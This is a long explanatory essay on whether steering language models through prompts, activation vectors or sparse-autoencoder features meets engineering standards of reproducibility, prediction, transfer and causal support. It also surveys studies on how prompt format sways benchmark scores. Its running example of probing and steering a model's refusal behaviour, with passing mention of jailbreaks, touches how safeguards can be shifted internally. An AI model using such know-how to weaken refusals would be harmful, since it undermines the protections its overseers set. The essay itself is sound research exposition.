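# What would make steering language models an engineering science

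## Three ways to steer a language model and four tests of a mature method

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and picking one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Retraining such a model to change its behaviour is expensive, so people have found cheaper ways to steer it while it runs. In prompt engineering, they reword the text they give it. In activation steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the values the model computes on the way to its answer. In concept intervention, they look for an internal variable that seems to stand for a concept and set it to a value they choose.

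People disagree about what kind of knowledge these practices rely on. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan complain that other researchers look down on prompting as alchemy, and they defend it as a behavioural science. Judging how far each practice has moved from craft towards engineering requires defining some terms and then applying some tests.

### From a prompt to the next word

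Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model's only job is to give each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

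P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". A formal letter and a string of slang both come out of this one operation, run again and again.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, which the model looks up in a table. The lists then go through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Neither block overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running total:

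hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token position, hₗ, is an activation. Ferrando and colleagues, like the wider literature, use "activations" and "representations" interchangeably. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) gives 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation for a typical model with seven billion weights. That makes 131,072 numbers per token, and over 13 million for a prompt of a hundred tokens. The model computes new activations for each prompt, but its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same.

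*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the last step in one line:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final activation at the last position. Layer normalisation, LN, rescales it, and the unembedding matrix W turns the result into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. If only two tokens could open an email, "Dear" with a score of 1 and "Hey" with a score of 2, softmax would give them 27% and 73%. Raising the score of "Dear" by 2 would swap the percentages. The program usually draws the next token at random with these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different email on each run.

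### Making a reply more formal

*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) uses pairs of sentences that differ in formality. In one pair, the formal sentence is "Are you posing a rhetorical question?" and the informal one is "Sounds like a rhetorical question :)". A company might have a customer-service model that writes like the informal sentence and want it to write like the formal one.

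**The company can reword the prompt.** It can put "Reply in a formal tone" above the customer's message, or paste in a few formal replies as examples. This changes the activations without anyone editing them or the weights directly, because the attention blocks mix the added tokens' activations into those of later tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering. The instruction's effect at a later token is the activation there with the instruction in place minus the activation at the same token without it. This difference can vary from token to token, and nobody chooses its values directly.

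**Add a direction.** In activation steering somebody does pick them:

h' = h + αv

The activation at a chosen layer is h, the steering vector is v, and α is a number that sets the strength. In the simplest recipe, v is the average activation on formal text minus the average on informal text. A negative α then pushes the text towards informality. The vector in *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) points towards informal language, so there a negative α should make text more formal. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when pushed towards formality, and with "LIT last night!" when pushed the other way.

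The formula leaves open which layer and which tokens to add the vector to. Scalena and colleagues compare adding it only at the first generated token, adding it at every token with constant strength, and letting the strength fall steadily to zero. α also has no standard unit, so its value means little without knowing the vector's length and where it is added. Kialy and colleagues scale v to length one and try strengths from −150 to 100, while Scalena and colleagues keep the vector at its natural length, add it to the outputs of the attention blocks, and try strengths from −1 to 4.

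If v is added at the last layer, and we ignore normalisation, the effect of a given α on the output is easy to calculate. The gap between the scores of "Dear" and "Hey" changes by α times the dot product of v with the difference between those two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix W. But experimenters usually add v at an earlier layer, and each later layer then transforms the altered activation nonlinearly. This calculation no longer applies, so in practice they measure the effect.

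Concept intervention needs to **set a variable**, but single numbers inside an activation rarely match single concepts. One common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active components called features. It typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), and its training penalises switching on many of them at once. Each feature has a fixed direction f and, at each token, a level a. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature that suits the company as an example. The feature is active on recommendations addressed to "you", and the paper suggests it may control formality, with weaker settings giving more casual text.

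*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the usual operation, clamping, which means setting a feature's level to a chosen number c. Because the autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up features, clamping one of them amounts to

h' = h + (c − a)f

as long as the experimenter keeps whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The difference from activation steering is in the bracket. Say a formality feature stands at 2 on a casual sentence and at 9 on a stiff one. Clamping it to 10 adds 8 units of f to the casual sentence and 1 to the stiff one. Steering along f with α = 8 adds 8 units to both, and the stiff sentence ends up at 17, perhaps well outside anything the model computes in ordinary use. Experimenters can also remove a variable by setting it to zero, or swap in the value it took while the model was processing some other text.

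The two internal practices can overlap. Kialy and colleagues build their steering vector by averaging the directions of ten sparse autoencoder features. Their method counts as activation steering because they add the vector at a fixed strength, whatever the features' current levels. The practices can also be used together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering vectors leave a model's parameters unchanged and that users can combine them with prompts. The company could use both, but it would then have to work out which one had made the difference.

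### Who can use them

Anyone who can type into a chat window can reword a prompt. The other two practices require access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model lack if its developer keeps the weights private. The developer can still use these practices, but outsiders can do so only if the developer gives them access. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) prompted a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write their test questions and instructions. They steered two smaller models with downloadable weights, because steering required them to read and change activations during generation.

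Concept intervention by sparse autoencoder also requires a trained autoencoder for the layer where it intervenes, and these are expensive to train. Kialy and colleagues used a published set and report that its coverage limited which layers they could study.

Access also affects what later researchers can check. Prompting is the easiest method to try because a team can prompt nearly any model, but the owner of a hosted model may update or withdraw it, and then researchers can no longer repeat the experiment. Downloaded weights stay the same, so researchers can rerun an experiment on the same model later.

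### Craft and engineering

Craft knowledge works for the person who has it, but it doesn't include an account of when it will fail. Mary Shaw, who studies software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, associates craft with intuition, folklore and progress through failure and repair (Shaw, in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, a set of lecture slides). Craft can still be successful. Shaw says Roman bridge builders made no deliberate use of mathematics to set the size or shape of a bridge, yet their methods lasted until the 19th century.

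Shaw describes engineering as drawing on codified knowledge, preferably science, and keeping that knowledge in reference works. In engineering, "analysis of design predicts properties of implementation", which matters a great deal for steering. For example, an engineer knows roughly how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. One effect is that engineering "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos".

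An engineering statement about steering would resemble a data sheet, with conditions, an expected effect, a tolerance and a failure range. To take an example with invented numbers, on one version of a model, for English emails of 50 to 300 words, a particular vector at layer 20 with α = 4 raises the formality score by 20 points, give or take 5, and above α = 6 the sentences start to become incoherent. A craft tip such as "tell the model it is a diplomat, it works every time" gives only the effect. Parts of such a data sheet already exist. Kialy and colleagues give an operating range for α, and they put its upper end at the point where perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, begins to climb steeply.

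Much of current practice falls between folklore and engineering. To set the strength of a vector, Subbiah and colleagues try whole numbers from 1 to 5 at two layers, testing each setting on five questions. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the desired trait and again for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they keep the one with the highest trait score, then search around it in steps of 0.1. Anyone can follow this procedure, which isn't true of folklore. But the search alone gives no reason to expect the same effect on other kinds of request. Engineers also tune by trial, though they can usually say under what conditions the tuned setting will work.

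None of this requires equations or any view of the model's internals. Holtzman and Tan argue that the demand for mathematical form is misplaced, and compare prompting to plant breeding, which had systematic methods long before anyone understood genes. This seems right, though incomplete. A breeder who can state what a cross will yield, in which soil and how often, has most of the information a data sheet needs, and a purely behavioural rule about prompts could provide the same kind of information. By the same reasoning, operating on activations does not by itself make a method more mature.

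### Four tests

The tests below turn the idea of a data sheet into things that somebody can check. All the examples are made up.

| Test | What it asks for | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The same result when the same people or others repeat the same test | Two teams run one formal-tone prompt on the same 500 emails and find the same average rise in formality | The second team finds no rise |
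| Predictive power | The size and direction of the effect, stated before measurement | A team forecasts a rise of 20 points and measures 19 | It forecasts a rise of 20 and measures a fall of 5 |
| Transfer | A prompt, vector or method that works on one model also works on another | A prompt written for one model makes a rival's model just as formal | The prompt stops working after an update |
| Causal support | Evidence that the effect comes from the named cause | A formality vector raises the score and a random vector of equal length does not | The random vector raises it just as much |

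All four tests depend on how we measure formality. Scalena and colleagues use the probability that a trained classifier assigns to "formal", while Kialy and colleagues ask a language model for a rating between 0 and 1. If the rating actually tracks length, for example, a method could do well on several of the tests while having little effect on formality.

Reproducing a result means matching its average over many runs, because random sampling makes individual replies differ. For a prompt, the second team needs to know the exact wording, the model version and the sampling settings. For a vector, it needs to know the layer, the token positions, the strength and the length of v.

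A prediction that a score will go up would come true about half the time by luck, so predicting the size of the change, within a stated tolerance, is a much stronger test. The prediction also has to cover inputs that weren't used to tune the method, because otherwise it only describes what the team has already seen.

Transfer means something different for each practice. A prompt is text, so anyone can paste it into another model. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers can't be added to an activation of a different length, and even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. So what transfers is usually the recipe for making a vector. Holtzman and Tan welcome the transfer test as a way to separate fundamental capabilities from the quirks of particular models. They leave open which prompts will keep working after a model update,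 which matters to anyone whose product depends on one.

Causal support is the least obvious of the four, because in one sense every steering experiment has it already. The experimenter changed something and the output changed. Zhang and colleagues write the basic comparison as

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where F is some measure of the output, o is an internal object such as an activation, and "do" means that the experimenter forces o to the value õ while holding all other causal factors constant. Holtzman and Tan regard a reworded prompt as an intervention of the same general kind, made at the model's input instead of inside it. A ΔF well away from zero establishes that the change to o mattered. It does not establish that o stands for formality. A large enough shove in any direction will change what a model writes, and an instruction to be formal also makes the prompt longer. That is why experimenters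 use control directions, and why a prompt needs a control as well, such as an added sentence of equal length about something else.

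## What a steering experiment can prove about causes

Suppose a company adds a formality vector to its model's activations and the replies become more formal. This directly shows that the change altered the output. A stronger claim is that the model contains a variable for formality, that the vector raised it, and that this variable makes the model write formally. The stronger claim doesn't follow directly from the experiment, but it matters in practice because it bears on whether the vector will still work next month on a different kind of email.

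Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose sorting causal claims with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's general scheme for causal questions. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one level can't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

### Three levels of causal question

Their main example is refusal, which is what a chatbot does when it declines a harmful request. At the level of association, researchers label a set of prompts by whether the model refused or complied, record the activations h at one layer, and check whether h helps to predict the outcome:

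p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to guess the label from the activations. If the probe does well, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the information could be present without the model using it, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. Joshi and colleagues describe an example in BERT, an older language model. Probes could identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but when another team removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words about as well as before.

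Prediction can also come from a common cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both. The philosopher Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, imagines choosing the barometer's reading with a random number generator and driving a nail through the dial to hold it there. After that, the reading no longer predicts storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the general pattern in Pearl's notation, which for the barometer comes to

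P(storm | reading) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading)) = P(storm)

To test whether an activation affects refusal, the experimenter replaces it with a chosen value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A clear difference means that changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model may be able to produce refusals too. It also doesn't guarantee that the change will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

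A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened, and its answer applies only to that case. For example, if a user jailbroke the model with a particular prompt, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? Pearl's method is to infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that most experiments on activations include only the change, because they lack a model of what to hold fixed.

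A steering experiment seems able to show what a raw activation causes. A researcher who saves the prompt, the weights and the random numbers used in sampling can rerun the same reply with one activation altered, which no doctor can do with a patient. It is harder to show what a concept causes, because to rerun the reply with only "harmfulness" turned up, the researcher must already know which numbers carry harmfulness and nothing else.

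### What the evidence can pin down

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question if we could compute it without error. One example is the average change in formality score over all English customer emails when we add v at layer 20 with α = 4. The question "Does the model have a concept of formality?" has no estimand until somebody defines a quantity that would answer it.

An estimand is identifiable if the available kind of evidence could settle its value. If it isn't identifiable, collecting more evidence of the same kind won't help. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, however many times we try, but we can immediately with a magnet.

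Steering has the same problem whenever two concepts occur together. Suppose the formality vector comes from texts in which the formal sentences are also polite. The vector might raise a formality variable, or a politeness variable that makes the text formal as a side effect. Testing it on ten thousand more polite business emails won't distinguish these hypotheses, because both predict the same results. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't separate. To separate these two, the company could ask the steered model for an angry letter of complaint. The insults should become more formal if the vector raises formality, but milder if it raises politeness.

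Sparse autoencoder features have this problem too, because several quite different sets of features can score about equally well in training. One set might separate speech from music while another blends them. So when a researcher labels a feature "speech" and clamps it, the label may depend on which set the training happened to produce. Joshi and co-authors have proved that a related method recovers the underlying concepts, up to their order and scale, if it learns from pairs of texts in which the concepts vary enough. But if sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't recover either one separately.

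### A handle is not yet a variable

Joshi and colleagues apply all this to a typical steering result. A vector v reliably shifts a model towards refusal or politeness, and people conclude that the model "has a refusal variable". What the experiment identifies is that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where y is the output. That makes v a handle on the behaviour. The stronger conclusion requires v to correspond to a variable that the model itself uses when it computes the behaviour. Yet v may mix several concepts, other directions may work just as well, or the effect may exploit some shortcut in the test prompts. Joshi and colleagues would be more convinced by a vector that kept working on new kinds of text, acted on a narrow part of the activation space, and combined with the model's other computations as a theory of them predicts. Experiments that edit one internal state and look for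 a specific predicted change aim at evidence of this sort.

Woodward's definition of an intervention explains the gap. To test whether X causes Y, an experimenter has to change X in a way that affects Y only through X. A drug trial breaks this rule if patients learn they are getting the drug and their hope helps them recover.

Suppose X is the raw activation at layer 20. Adding αv meets the condition because the vector can affect the output only through that activation. If X is instead a formality variable, adding αv meets the condition only if v changes nothing else that affects the wording. The same experiment can therefore meet the condition for the activation but not for formality. A random control vector of the same length helps rule out a general disturbance as the cause, but it can't rule out politeness, because a random direction is unlikely to raise politeness much.

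In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer models along sparse autoencoder features to produce texts for experiments on readers, such as testing what makes a comment at a council meeting seem civil. They write that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and will probably disturb related features as well. As a partial safeguard, they prefer features whose measured intensity rises in proportion to the steering strength, α. If the intensity levels off while α keeps growing, the extra steering is more likely to be affecting other concepts. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, features at layer 20 averaged 1.71 on their measure of proportional response, against 0.44 at layer 9 and 0.92 at layer 31. But they measure intensity by how closely the activations line up with the steered feature's direction, so a high score doesn't establish that readers would notice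 the intended change, or only that change.

Researchers often blur the difference between a handle and a variable when they describe their results. Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, to compare the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. The claims came from 50 papers on the internal workings of models. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of Pearl's scheme than the method reached. One of their standard examples of this mismatch is "Steering controls concept X". The figure drops to 47% when conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused.

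Neither number is very reliable. Seven language models agreed only moderately when they classified the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The researchers' materials are also inconsistent. The instructions for classifying claims treat "encodes" as counterfactual language, while the paper's checklist for practitioners puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure to judge whether the findings are true, but it does suggest that readers should check what the experimenters changed before trusting the verb used to describe the result.

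### The range over which a cause works

A way of controlling a model can still be good engineering even if it works only under some conditions. Woodward argues that a relation can be causal without being a universal law, as long as it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some range of interventions on its variables.

Woodward borrows an example from Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of econometrics. Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and finds an accurate relation between pressure on the gas pedal and top speed. This may be enough to drive at a chosen speed. But the relation fails on a hill, in a headwind, with different fuel, or after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs. Stamping on the pedal hard enough breaks the relation altogether. Woodward considers it causal and even explanatory within its range, though the explanation is shallow.

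This is close to what an engineer means by an operating range. Woodward distinguishes changes to the variables in a relation from changes to background conditions, and a data sheet for a steering vector should list both. The permitted values of α are the interventions under which the relation holds, while the model version, language and email length are background conditions. Incoherent text at high α corresponds to the broken pedal, and a model update to the new spark plugs. A team could fill in the data sheet by testing, without finding out what v represents.

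The trouble is that nobody can test every background condition, and the pedal rule gives no hint about which untested one will break it. A deeper theory sometimes does. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is PV = RT, where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and R is a constant. The van der Waals equation adds two corrections:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

In the van der Waals equation, the constant a reflects the attraction between molecules, and b reflects their size. Both corrections become negligible when the volume V is large, and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. They matter when V is small, so we can use the equation to estimate roughly where the simpler law will fail. A comparable theory of steering would let a team use measurements of a model to predict where a vector should stop working.

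Joshi and colleagues similarly argue for identification even when a method already works, because its success may not carry over to new conditions. They accept that steering vectors can induce refusal, and that concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. But edits to a model's stored facts can revert when somebody paraphrases the question, steering vectors can become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes can fail when the data shift. Those risks may be fine for exploration, but in safety-critical uses people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working. They can use identification results to learn which assumption to check and which failure to expect. For the formality vector, the assumption is that formality and politeness varied separately in the source texts. If they didn't, the company should expect trouble with messages that need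 to be formal and firm, such as a final demand for payment.

Nanda and colleagues argue, more pragmatically, for choosing measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and judging methods by how well they do on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the task but failure at the goal. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether formal identification would rule out those explanations with less effort than a wide set of stress tests. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can forecast failures, so it has not yet shown the predictive power it is meant to help steering methods achieve.

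### A prompt changes several things at once

An experimenter has complete control over a prompt's text, so rewording it is a clean intervention on the text, but it is unclear which property of the text caused the effect. "You are an expert physicist" assigns a role, names a topic, lengthens the prompt and sets a serious tone. If a team randomly assigns physics questions to prompts with or without this sentence, and accuracy is higher with it, then the sentence raised accuracy. The result doesn't show whether the mention of expertise caused the increase.

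Social scientists met this problem earlier, in experiments on speeches and advertisements. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, argue that nearly all causal inferences from text depend on a latent representation, a simplified description that stands in for the text's full wording. Estimating that description can create an identification problem or lead to overfitting. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) surveys several approaches to finding the treatment inside a text. In one, Fong and Grimmer discover groups of treatments from a collection of documents. In another, Imai and Nakamura have a generative model produce or reproduce the texts, then use its internal representation to estimate effects.

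Feldman and colleagues explain why measuring everything else about a text and adjusting for it statistically can backfire. A fair comparison needs treated and untreated texts that are otherwise alike. But a rich enough numerical description of a text also captures the treatment, so no untreated text matches a treated one. A cruder description allows matches but misses things that should have been held constant. They therefore remove the information about the treatment from the description before adjusting. In partly simulated data, where they knew the true effects, this gave better estimates than adjusting for the full description.

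Prompt engineers have an easier option, because they can write the missing texts themselves. Here is a design with invented numbers, in which each prompt gets its own random 1,000 physics questions:

| | No topic | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| No role | "Here is a question." 60% correct | "Here is a question in physics." 66% correct |
| Role | "You are an expert." 61% correct | "You are an expert in physics." 68% correct |

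Most of the 8-point gain from the first prompt to the last comes from naming the topic. Adding the topic raises accuracy by 6 points without the expert role (66 − 60) and by 7 with it (68 − 61), for an average of 6.5. Adding the role raises accuracy by 1 point without the topic (61 − 60) and by 2 with it (68 − 66), for an average of 1.5. A team that compared only the first and last prompts might wrongly credit the whole gain to the role.

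Each average effect has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the topic effect is clear and the role effect is indistinguishable from zero. The role seems to help 1 point more when the topic is present, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. Measuring this difference as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many questions.

Adding the role doesn't change the sentence length, since both sentences in each column have the same number of words. But "You are an expert" both addresses the model directly and attributes expertise to it, so the design can't separate those two effects. It also can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the two words the topic adds. Testing four components in every combination takes 2⁴ = 16 prompts. Each cell also needs several wordings, or the result may hold only for the four particular sentences tested.

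Some recent studies of personas, descriptions of a person whose viewpoint the model should adopt, use parts of this approach. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) varies only the wording of a prompt, only its examples, or both, and expresses 57 personal attributes through 287 different statements. *What's the Difference?* (2025) analyses three opinion questions separately to keep out topic effects, with 500 outputs for each combination of question and persona. With a "conservative" persona and a question about discrimination, the model tended to shift from a plain "true" or "false" towards answers with words like "partially", a change in form that could not be seen by counting only the "true" replies.

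The choice of baseline matters too. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant details such as names or colours frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. A team that compares an expert persona only with no persona therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of adding any persona.

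### Prompting as behavioural science

Joshi and colleagues agree with one point in Holtzman and Tan's defence of prompting, that changing a prompt is an intervention. Work on activations therefore doesn't provide a higher level of evidence just because it happens inside the model. Holtzman and Tan compare language models to an intelligent alien species, and suggest that we might learn things by playing a simple card game with the aliens that would be hard to learn by dissecting them.

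McCoy and colleagues' best example involves shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They found that a model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse on other shifts. An experiment like this can change only one number in the prompt, so there is little doubt about which part of the prompt made the difference. The explanation that the model handles common shifts better because of its training data is an inference, because nobody retrained the model on different data to check it.

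Most prompts aren't so tidy, and Holtzman and Tan praise this "productive vagueness" of language. They say "think step by step" invokes a rich cluster of associations that the model has learned, whereas an activation-based method would need a precise direction. This vagueness is useful for discovering what a model can do, but it makes it harder to tell why the instruction worked, because any of those associations, alone or in combination, could have caused the effect. Holtzman and Tan partly concede this when they warn that people can confuse their own understanding of words with the model's. For example, a person may regard a comma as meaningless, while the model has learned that well-placed commas tend to accompany correct answers.

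They also answer the charge of prompt hacking, which is trying many prompts and reporting the one with the best score. In their view, a model can answer questions only as part of a system that includes a prompt and a sampling method. Only that whole system can be evaluated, so a better prompt reveals a real capability of it. That's a reasonable view of capability, but the winning score is still a biased estimate. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good prompts, each on its own 1,000 questions, with a standard error of 1.5 points. On average, luck alone will put the best score almost 3 points above that prompt's true accuracy. The team can correct this by testing the winner again on fresh questions. If it doesn't, others who run the same prompt will probably find a smaller gain or none.

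## Experiments that change a prompt's wording or format but not its meaning

The 20 prompts in the example were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, but real prompts that mean the same thing may not be equally good. To find out, researchers keep the task, the questions and the model the same, change only the prompt's wording or layout, and measure how much the score changes. If an extra colon can change a score by ten points, published accuracies will be hard to reproduce.

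### Spread and rank

Many of these experiments report the spread, which is a model's highest accuracy on any of the tested prompts minus its lowest. They often also check whether the prompt changes which model comes first. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which two models answer the same 1,000 questions under two layouts:

| | Layout 1, "Answer:" | Layout 2, "ANSWER -" | Average | Spread |
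|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 66% | 70% | 8 points |
| Model B | 68% | 72% | 70% | 4 points |

A team that tests only layout 1 will conclude that A is better by 6 points, and a team that tests only layout 2 will conclude that B is. The standard error of each gap is about 2 points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Which model to buy depends on who controls the prompt. A company that writes its own prompt should choose A, which reaches 74% at its best. A company whose customers write the prompts might prefer B, which never falls below 68%.

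Keeping the meaning fixed is the hard part of designing these experiments. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) uses software to swap medical terms for synonyms, and gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", the act of listening to sounds inside the body. That swap changes the meaning from an act to an instrument, so a model that changes its answer may have read the question correctly.

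### The first large measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by keeping the words the same and varying only the layout. Their tool, FormatSpread, draws layouts from a small grammar. A prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separate them with two vertical bars. The grammar lists other separators, spacings, capitalisations and ways of numbering the options. Running every layout on every question would take too much computation, so the tool uses half its allotted computation to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst, dropping unpromising candidates early.

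*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 tasks, mostly with ten random layouts per task. The prompts contained one or five solved examples. The median spread in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The famous 76-point spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, was the largest. For the LLaMA-2 models, a fifth of the tasks consistently had spreads of at least 15 points. Neither larger models nor more examples eliminated these differences.

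Rank swaps like the one in the table were also fairly common. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording instead. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased each task's instruction, and a person removed the faulty paraphrases. This left an average of 240 per task on one of the three benchmarks and 175 on another. The full study covered 6.5 million instances, 39 tasks and 20 models. Sixteen were open models with up to 15 billion weights, including Flan-T5, T0, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon. The other four were OpenAI models, which were evaluated in a smaller test.

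Kendall's W measures how similarly models rank across paraphrases of a prompt. It is 1 if every paraphrase puts the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the orders become unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On harder reasoning tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. One model came first on a reasoning task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%.

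Some of the variation in scores between paraphrases is noise, because each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 5 points at 50% accuracy. Noise can't explain all of it, since differences between paraphrases were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically written paraphrases. But those differences could arise either because the models' answers got worse or because the scoring software failed to recognise good ones.

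### How scoring can create a difference

Suppose the software in the invented example accepts only replies that begin with the letter of the correct option. Under layout 2, model A writes "The answer is C" on 80 questions where C is correct, and the software marks all 80 wrong. Under layout 1, model B answers 40 questions with the correct option's text but not its letter, and the software marks those wrong too. If a person regrades the replies, A scores 74% and B scores 72% under both layouts, so the models no longer swap ranks and both spreads fall to zero.

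Log-likelihood scoring can go wrong in a less visible way. The software looks up the probability the model gives each option as the continuation of the prompt and records the most likely option as the answer, without generating a reply. Suppose a prompt specifies replies of the form "I have chosen option C". A model that follows this instruction might give "I" a probability of 97%, "A" 0.2% and "C" 0.1%. The software compares only the letters, so it records "A", although the model would have gone on to write "option C". A prompt that specifies a bare letter wouldn't cause this error, so the model's accuracy appears to differ between the two prompts.

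Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion weights (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They scored the replies with the usual software where it existed. They also gave a language model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the answer.

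On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, a relative of the models in FormatSpread, it reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to under 2. On mathematics problems, the usual software already recognised equivalent expressions and its scores agreed closely with the judge's, so careful software can do the same job as a judge.

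This is strong evidence about average accuracy but weaker evidence about rankings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50 even with the judge. The correlation of 0.90 that the researchers report for all seven models is presumably high partly because the commercial models are easy to tell apart from the small ones.

Results on individual questions still vary a good deal with the prompt template. Hua and colleagues had people grade a model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can hide such changes. If switching prompts turns 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth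 of the outcomes have changed.

### What later experiments still find

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B, 29 for Gemma-2-9B and 16 for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the character.

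GPT-4o had the largest spread, nearly 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Without the question mark and the colon, its spread falls to about 18 points, from 79% to 61%.

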